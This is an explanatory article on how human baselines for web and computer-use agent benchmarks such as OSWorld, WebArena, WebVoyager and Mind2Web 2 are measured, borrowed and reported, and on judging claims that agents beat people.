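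Newer judges don't all err in this direction. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B wrongly passed 7 of 150 runs and wrongly failed 14, which lowered the overall success rate by 4.7 points. The judge agreed with human labels on only 86% of the runs. The wrong passes offset half of the wrong failures in the overall rate, but every wrong verdict still affects a task-by-task comparison. Evaluators have to measure the direction of a grader's errors for each benchmark. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* page warns that human and automatic judges can give the same agent different scores.

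#### Reviewing both sides equally

Human review is also an imperfect standard. Dong and colleagues had two language models and two groups of people label the same set of 104 runs, which they had deliberately filled with difficult cases. The share of wrong failures ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on which model or group labelled the runs.

Screenshots also help reviewers find runs that were wrongly failed. When the researchers removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 such runs instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. If the agents' records include screenshots and the people's don't, reviewers will probably correct more scoring mistakes for the agents than for the people.

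The team should run one grader on all the answers, then have reviewers check equal-sized random samples of passes and failures from both people and agents. The reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an agent produced an answer. For search tasks, this means copying the answers into the same plain format, although a 3,000-word report may still reveal that an agent wrote it. If the review changes any verdicts, the team should use the error rate in each sample to correct both success rates. Correcting only the reviewed verdicts would leave the errors in the rest.

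Reviewers can also compare why people and agents fail. For each failed run, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* records the first mistake that seriously reduced the chance of success, and whether the task was complete before the agent stopped. The same labels would work for people, who can also finish a task and then spoil it. Among the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues identified, the most common problem was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed no results. Few people would do that, but they might well overlook a condition, as they often did in *Mind2Web 2*.

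### The same agent under different rules

Different testing rules can change the same agent's score by more than many of the gaps between people and agents. OpenAI reported a success rate of 87% for Operator on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% for Operator on their revised version, *Emergence WebVoyager*, which has 535 tasks and much stricter rules.

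| Condition | Earlier WebVoyager tests | *Emergence WebVoyager* |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The agent could switch to another site or a search engine | Only the named site counts |
| Dates | Fixed in the task; each team updated them in its own way | A script sets them relative to the test date |
| CAPTCHAs | Some teams counted them as failures, others didn't report them | A person may solve them |
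| Retries | Rules varied or were not reported | Allowed only after outside faults, such as an outage |
| Grading | By people, software or both | Two reviewers with written criteria for each task |

The 18-point drop does not show that Operator became less capable. Earlier teams had also chosen their own tasks. The developers of Browser Use, another agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of these only difficult. Browser Use's developers then had people check only the runs that software had marked as failed or unclear, so the check could raise the score but not lower it. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original required five.

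Changes to the tasks probably explain part of Operator's lower score. About 15% of the original tasks were so easy that a model could answer them from memory or with one search. If Operator solved all of these, it must have solved about 85% of the others to reach 87% overall. Around 10% of the new benchmark's tasks need deeper reasoning, more steps or live content. If Operator had failed all of these but solved 85% of the rest, it would still have scored about 76%. The remaining difference would then come from stricter rules, different grading, or changes to the websites and to Operator itself.

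This calculation is rough because OpenAI left out an unknown number of tasks and the grading method behind its 87% is unknown. Most of the researchers behind the other figure work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, so they may have a conflict of interest. However, their figure is easier to check because their rules are public and their two reviewers agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts.

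If people had scored 80% on WebVoyager, Operator would be ahead of them under OpenAI's test and well behind under the stricter one. To know which comparison is right, researchers would have to give people the same test as the agent. A person who finds a suitable recipe on the wrong website would fail, just as the agent does. If staff solve CAPTCHAs for the agent, the time people spend solving their own should not count.

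The human and agent tasks also need to cover the same mix of websites. Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. If people were tested mostly on shopping and the agent mostly on hotel searches, their overall scores could differ widely even if they were equally good on each site.

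## Reporting a human baseline and judging a published one

Developers who compare an agent with people often take the human score from an earlier paper instead of testing people themselves. The tasks, the grader or both may have changed since that paper was published.

### OSWorld's 72.36%

The human score in *OSWorld* comes from computer science students new to both the tasks and the software. Their median time was 112 seconds per task, though many tasks took 15 minutes or more.

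The paper's main text doesn't give the number of students, but its human score seems to rest on one attempt per task. The success rates for the five groups of tasks range from 70.51% for everyday programs, such as the browser and email, to 75% for operating system tasks. These rates match whole numbers of successes that add up to exactly 267 of the 369 tasks. With one attempt per task, chance alone gives the score a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, before accounting for differences between students.

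In July 2025, the benchmark's maintainers released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified, after about ten people had spent roughly two months working through some 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and reworded tasks only where necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the release updated most of the instructions and that about another 10% have changed since. Many people still call the revised benchmark "OSWorld", so readers can't tell from the name which tasks an agent attempted.

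The human score stayed the same. When XLANG Lab announced the revision, it compared the best agent's 60.76% with the "~72% from our original study" and concluded that agents had reached 84.4% of human capability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A footnote cites the original paper for the human figure. OpenAI was therefore comparing an agent's score on the revised tasks with students' score on the 2024 tasks. Readers would discover this only if they followed the footnote and knew about the revision.

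#### What the repairs could have done to the human score

Some of the repairs would probably have helped the students too, while others affect only agents.

| Repair | Example | Likely effect on the students' score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept more correct answers | A task asked for two data files to be joined but not what to do with the header rows; the grader now accepts any valid way | Up |
| Clarify the wording | Some image-editing tasks confused resizing the image with resizing one layer of it | Up |
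| Add a restriction | The instruction now allows only the program's built-in features | Down, if students had used something else |
| Follow a changed website | Speedtest.net removed the export function that a task needed | Little, if the students worked before the change |
| Get agents past blocks | Agents reach some websites through a relay server | None |

Dong and colleagues found in their audit that 10.7% of the failures recorded for agents were the grader's mistakes. At that rate, about 11 of the students' 102 recorded failures were successes. Correcting them would raise the students' score to 75.3%, just above GPT-5.4's, which would eliminate the model's lead. This is only an illustration, because the rate for people could be higher or lower than the rate for agents.

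The agent's score also depends on details of the setup. OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7% for another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The same model scored 74.0% with a new setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution, which moved it from almost eight points below the human figure to nearly two points above it. The new setting is arguably fairer, since the students could presumably see the screen clearly, but it alone changed the score by more than three times GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points.

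Even the number of tasks can vary. According to the *OSWorld* website, developers may leave out eight Google Drive tasks, which often fail to load properly, but should report whether they did. If an agent scores 75% on the other 361 tasks, including those eight would put its score between 73.4% and 75.5%.

#### How large a lead is convincing?

GPT-5.4's lead mostly shows that the agent and the students were probably at a similar level. A ten-point lead would be much stronger evidence that the agent was better. With this many tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. To close a ten-point gap, the repairs would also have to turn 37 of the students' 102 failures into successes. That is possible with 300 reported problems, but many involved websites that had changed or that blocked agents, which probably caused few of the students' failures.

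Even then, the agent would have beaten only students who were learning the software as they went. Epoch AI expects that many of the longest times come from people figuring out unfamiliar programs such as GIMP, an image editor. Somebody who uses GIMP every week would be faster and probably more accurate. A developer who reports a ten-point lead should therefore write that the agent outperformed "students new to the software" rather than "humans".

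A new human baseline for the revised tasks would cost only about $1,500 at the $25 an hour assumed in the worked plan. One attempt at each of the 361 tasks would take about 60 hours at ten minutes per task, which is generous given the median of under two minutes. The existing scripts could grade the attempts. The old score will also be of no use for OSWorld 2.0, a new version that the website has recommended since June 2026.

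### WebArena's two human scores

Papers give the human success rate on WebArena as either about 78% or 88%. Both numbers come from real tests, but the tests used different people and tasks. Another benchmark has a similar number, which adds to the confusion.

| Score | Reported in | People | Tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.24% | WebArena's own paper | Five computer science graduate students | 170 WebArena tasks, each from a different template | Mean of 110 seconds |
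| 88% | OSWorld's paper | Computer science students | 100 tasks sampled from WebArena | Median of 35 seconds |
| 88.7% | VisualWebArena's paper | Seven college students | 230 VisualWebArena tasks, one per template | Some gave up on searches after 5 to 10 minutes |

A template is a pattern, such as a question about a product's price, that researchers fill in with different details to make several tasks.

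*WebArena* (2023) gives a human success rate of 78.24% in its conclusion, shortly after describing the benchmark's 812 tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats both numbers together, which could suggest that people attempted all 812. One attempt per task could not produce that rate, because 635 successes would be 78.20% and 636 would be 78.33%. The rate matches 133 successes in 170 attempts. Readers can use the same check on any percentage given to two decimal places.

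The difference between 78% and 88% is slightly larger than chance would normally produce with samples of this size. The times don't help explain it, because a few long attempts can raise a mean far above a median. Neither score is more correct, so a paper that reports only one should name the study it came from.

A citation can point to the wrong study. Shen and colleagues repeat the 88% in their appendix but cite the WebArena paper, which reports 78.24%. The mistake is harder to spot because *VisualWebArena* (2024) reports 88.7%, and anyone who searches for a human score of about 88% may find that figure first. VisualWebArena extends WebArena with tasks that involve images, so its score can't replace either of the other two.

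A later paper can also change what the number means. *WebATLAS* (2025), which presents a web agent with a memory, takes the 78% human success rate as a sign that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed". But students completed 88 of 100 sampled WebArena tasks for the OSWorld paper, which would be very unlikely if 22% of the tasks were impossible. Most of the human failures in VisualWebArena were also ordinary mistakes, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wishlist. Some WebArena tasks are certainly broken, but the human failure rate doesn't measure how many.

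WebArena has changed since both tests. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a release with audited tasks, checked reference answers and new graders. OpenAI reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on this version and doesn't compare it with a human score. Comparing it with the 78% or 88% that people scored before these changes would repeat the OSWorld mistake.

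### How to borrow a baseline

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, also borrow their human scores, but they explain where each one comes from. CogArena tests agents on ten browser-based experiments from psychology and related fields. In one, the agent has to tell phishing emails from genuine ones. No human participants have yet completed CogArena's versions of the experiments, so the researchers compare the agents' accuracy with results from the original studies.

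An appendix lists the study behind each baseline, how the researchers obtained the number, and how their experiment differs from the original. They calculated 24 of the 31 accuracy baselines from data the original researchers had released, derived three from published statistics, and set the other four themselves. Where an original study had several conditions, they used only the participants whose condition matched their own, which meant 99 of the 296 participants in the phishing experiment.

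The appendix also gives the likely direction of an error where the researchers can tell. In one memory experiment, the original participants had to recognise photographs, while CogArena uses generated shapes and patterns. The shapes are probably easier to tell apart, so people would do better on CogArena's version than the original participants did. Using the borrowed score therefore makes the agents look better relative to humans than they are.

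An error like this carries straight through to CogArena's accuracy score, which is

Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where x is the agent's result, μ is the average human result, σ is the standard deviation between people, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. An agent that matches the average person scores 0.5. Suppose that an agent gets 85% right and the borrowed baseline is 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent scores 0.69 and looks better than most people. If people would have averaged 90% on the new version, the agent should have scored only 0.31.

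Fernandez and colleagues conclude that they can't claim anything about how agents compare with people on CogArena itself. Human data is their first priority for the next release. Until then, they rely more on testing whether an effect goes in the same direction as in people, such as whether accuracy improves when the task gets easier, because the direction is more likely to hold across versions than an exact percentage.

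A developer using the OSWorld figure could follow the same practice in three sentences: "The human score is 72.36%, from students new to the software who attempted the original 369 tasks for the 2024 paper. Our agent attempted 361 tasks from the revised version, which has different instructions and graders. We don't know how people would score on it." Including this would have made OpenAI's announcement only slightly longer, but also less impressive.

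### What papers leave out

Even a careful developer can't describe a borrowed baseline if the original paper omits the details. *HumanVQA* audited 101 reports on image benchmarks, which included 49 human baselines. The reports gave a time limit for only one baseline and the screen resolution for only one, and they omitted the number of people for 28. The original studies may have been well run, but readers have no way to check.

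The researchers then tested how much such details matter. They gave 153 people questions about 960 images under four sets of conditions. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people under the first set of conditions and only six under the second. A paper could thus accurately report either that most models beat people or that most don't, depending on which conditions it used.

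On questions that originally had more than two options, people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points higher when they were given only two. For one benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%, but people in the new study reached at most 60.6%. They saw each picture at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see.

These exact effects won't carry over to web tasks, where people can look at the page for longer than 80 milliseconds. But time limits and window sizes also matter in web tasks, and reporting them takes only a line.

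Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found similar gaps in papers where people rate text written by AI. They read 284 papers in full and gave credit for any information on a point, however brief. Even so, only about half of the papers included the guidelines that raters followed, and hardly any calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. Rating text differs from providing a human baseline, but the findings suggest that poor reporting is not limited to research on images.

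### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* probably has the most detailed list of what to report about a human baseline. It is a standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, written after consultation with 23 experts. It covers the reports that developers publish with new models and sets two levels for each point.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
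|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the team recruited them; anything about recruitment likely to bias the sample |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics, such as an average | A measure of uncertainty; the reason for choosing these statistics; any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | How the team motivated people; time actually spent on a typical question; any problems during the test |

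A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. The reason can be that a human test would be illegal or too expensive, or that it would be uninformative because weaker models already do far better than experts.

Under STREAM, the developer's own report must contain all this information, even if somebody else ran the human test and described it elsewhere. A footnote to the original paper would not be enough. STREAM doesn't apply to OpenAI's OSWorld result, which has nothing to do with chemistry or biology, but the rule would be just as useful for web tasks. Developers who use figures such as OSWorld's would have to read the original study closely, which would make them more likely to notice that the tasks have changed.

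The standard warns that unmotivated people may produce a low baseline, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is. On a web benchmark, a low baseline makes the agent look more capable, which helps a company that wants to sell it. Developers of web agents therefore have less reason to look for faults in a low human score, which gives readers more reason to check it.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a bad study can earn full credit if it is reported accurately. It also omits several details that matter for web tasks, including the date of each attempt, the state of the browser, the rules for stopping the clock and the need to cite sources. A provenance record has to add these.

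### A provenance record for Mind2Web 2

The one-page record below uses the *Mind2Web 2* human study as an example. Its last column lists details that neither the printed instructions nor the results table specifies.

| Entry | What the study did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Producer and date | The benchmark's own researchers, 2025 | Dates of the human attempts |
| Task version | 30 tasks drawn at random, before the changes of October 2025 | Which of the 30 have changed since |
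| People | Seven, all of whom had passed two trial tasks | Background, recruitment, pay and number who failed the trial |
| Prior knowledge | Nobody attempted a task they had created or reviewed; people declared other knowledge before starting | How often people declared any, and what happened next |
| Attempts | Three people per task, 90 planned | How many the team excluded or repeated |
| Browser | Clean Chrome window, no signing in, no incognito mode; personal extensions allowed | Language, location and resets between tasks |
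| AI tools | Banned | Whether people could use AI summaries on search pages |
| Timing | Chrome extension with a 30-minute idle cut-off; reading the task and tidying the answer don't count | Version of the extension, and whether it counts idle minutes before the cut-off |
| Giving up | Allowed after 30 minutes without a clear path, or after an hour in any case | How many people gave up, and when |
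| Recording | Screen video and the extension's log | How many recordings somebody reviewed |
| Sources | A link for every statement | Time between each answer and the saved copy of its pages |
| Grader | Automatic, with a rubric for each task | Error rate on human answers |
| Results | 54% full success, 79% partial completion, 83% Pass@3, mean of 18.4 minutes | Confidence interval, and the time of each attempt |
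| Agents | Ten systems, three runs each on 120 tasks | Scores on the 30 tasks that people attempted |

*Mind2Web 2* documents its human study better than most benchmarks do, and a typical paper would leave many of the other entries blank. Of the gaps, the missing agent scores on the 30 shared tasks matter most, because they could change the headline comparison. The missing dates matter for tasks about prices or hotel rooms but hardly at all for one about an old software commit. The extension's version number matters only for reproducing the times.

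A team running a new study should fill in the record as it goes, because details such as the browser's language take seconds to note at the time but may be forgotten a year later. The team should also give the record a version number and publish it next to the score, so that anyone who copies the score can copy the conditions. If the benchmark changes, the team should keep the old record online and note which task version it describes.

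### Judging a claim to beat people

The questions below start with the ones that are quickest to answer and most likely to settle the matter.

1. **Who measured the human score?** Follow the citation to the study that tested the people. If that study gives a different number, as with the 88% for WebArena, find out where the number came from before going further.

2. **Did people and the agent attempt the same version of the same tasks?** Compare the dates, the number of tasks and any word such as "Verified" in the name. If the versions differ, a small lead means little. If people attempted only a sample, look for the agent's score on that sample.

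3. **Who were the people?** Replace "humans" in the claim with a description of the actual participants and see whether it still sounds important. "Better than students who had never opened the program" may matter a great deal to a beginner and very little to a design firm.

4. **What did each side have to work with?** Check the time limit, tools, number of tries and browser, including whether a website blocked the agent.

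5. **Did the same grader score both?** If not, look for evidence of how often each grader is wrong, and in which direction.

6. **Is the lead larger than the likely errors?** Compare it with the margin of chance for both scores, and with how far the agent's own score moves when someone changes a setting.

7. **Does the claim go further than the tasks?** A result on shopping and booking doesn't show that an agent is better than people at using the web in general.

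The claim that GPT-5.4 outperformed people on OSWorld passes the first question but fails the second. Some newer results pass both. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested people and agents on the first release of OS-Omni, whose 300 tasks stay fixed so that later results remain comparable. On the 48 Linux tasks, people with basic software skills completed 74.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8%. The third and fourth questions have only partial answers, because the paper's account of the human study doesn't give the number of participants or a time limit, while agents could take up to 300 steps. But Gemini's lead is 21 points, and chance would explain only about 14 even if just one person had attempted each task.

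OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was the best agent on the 48 web tasks, scoring 87.5% against 76.9% for people. With so few tasks, that lead of almost 11 points could be chance, though it would be convincing on OSWorld's 369 tasks. On iPhone tasks, the best agent scored 41.7% and people scored 75.2%. The results therefore support a claim that Gemini 4 Argon beats people with basic skills on these Linux tasks, and they make it likely but not certain that GPT-6-Astra beats them on the web tasks. They contradict any claim that either agent is better than people at using computers in general.
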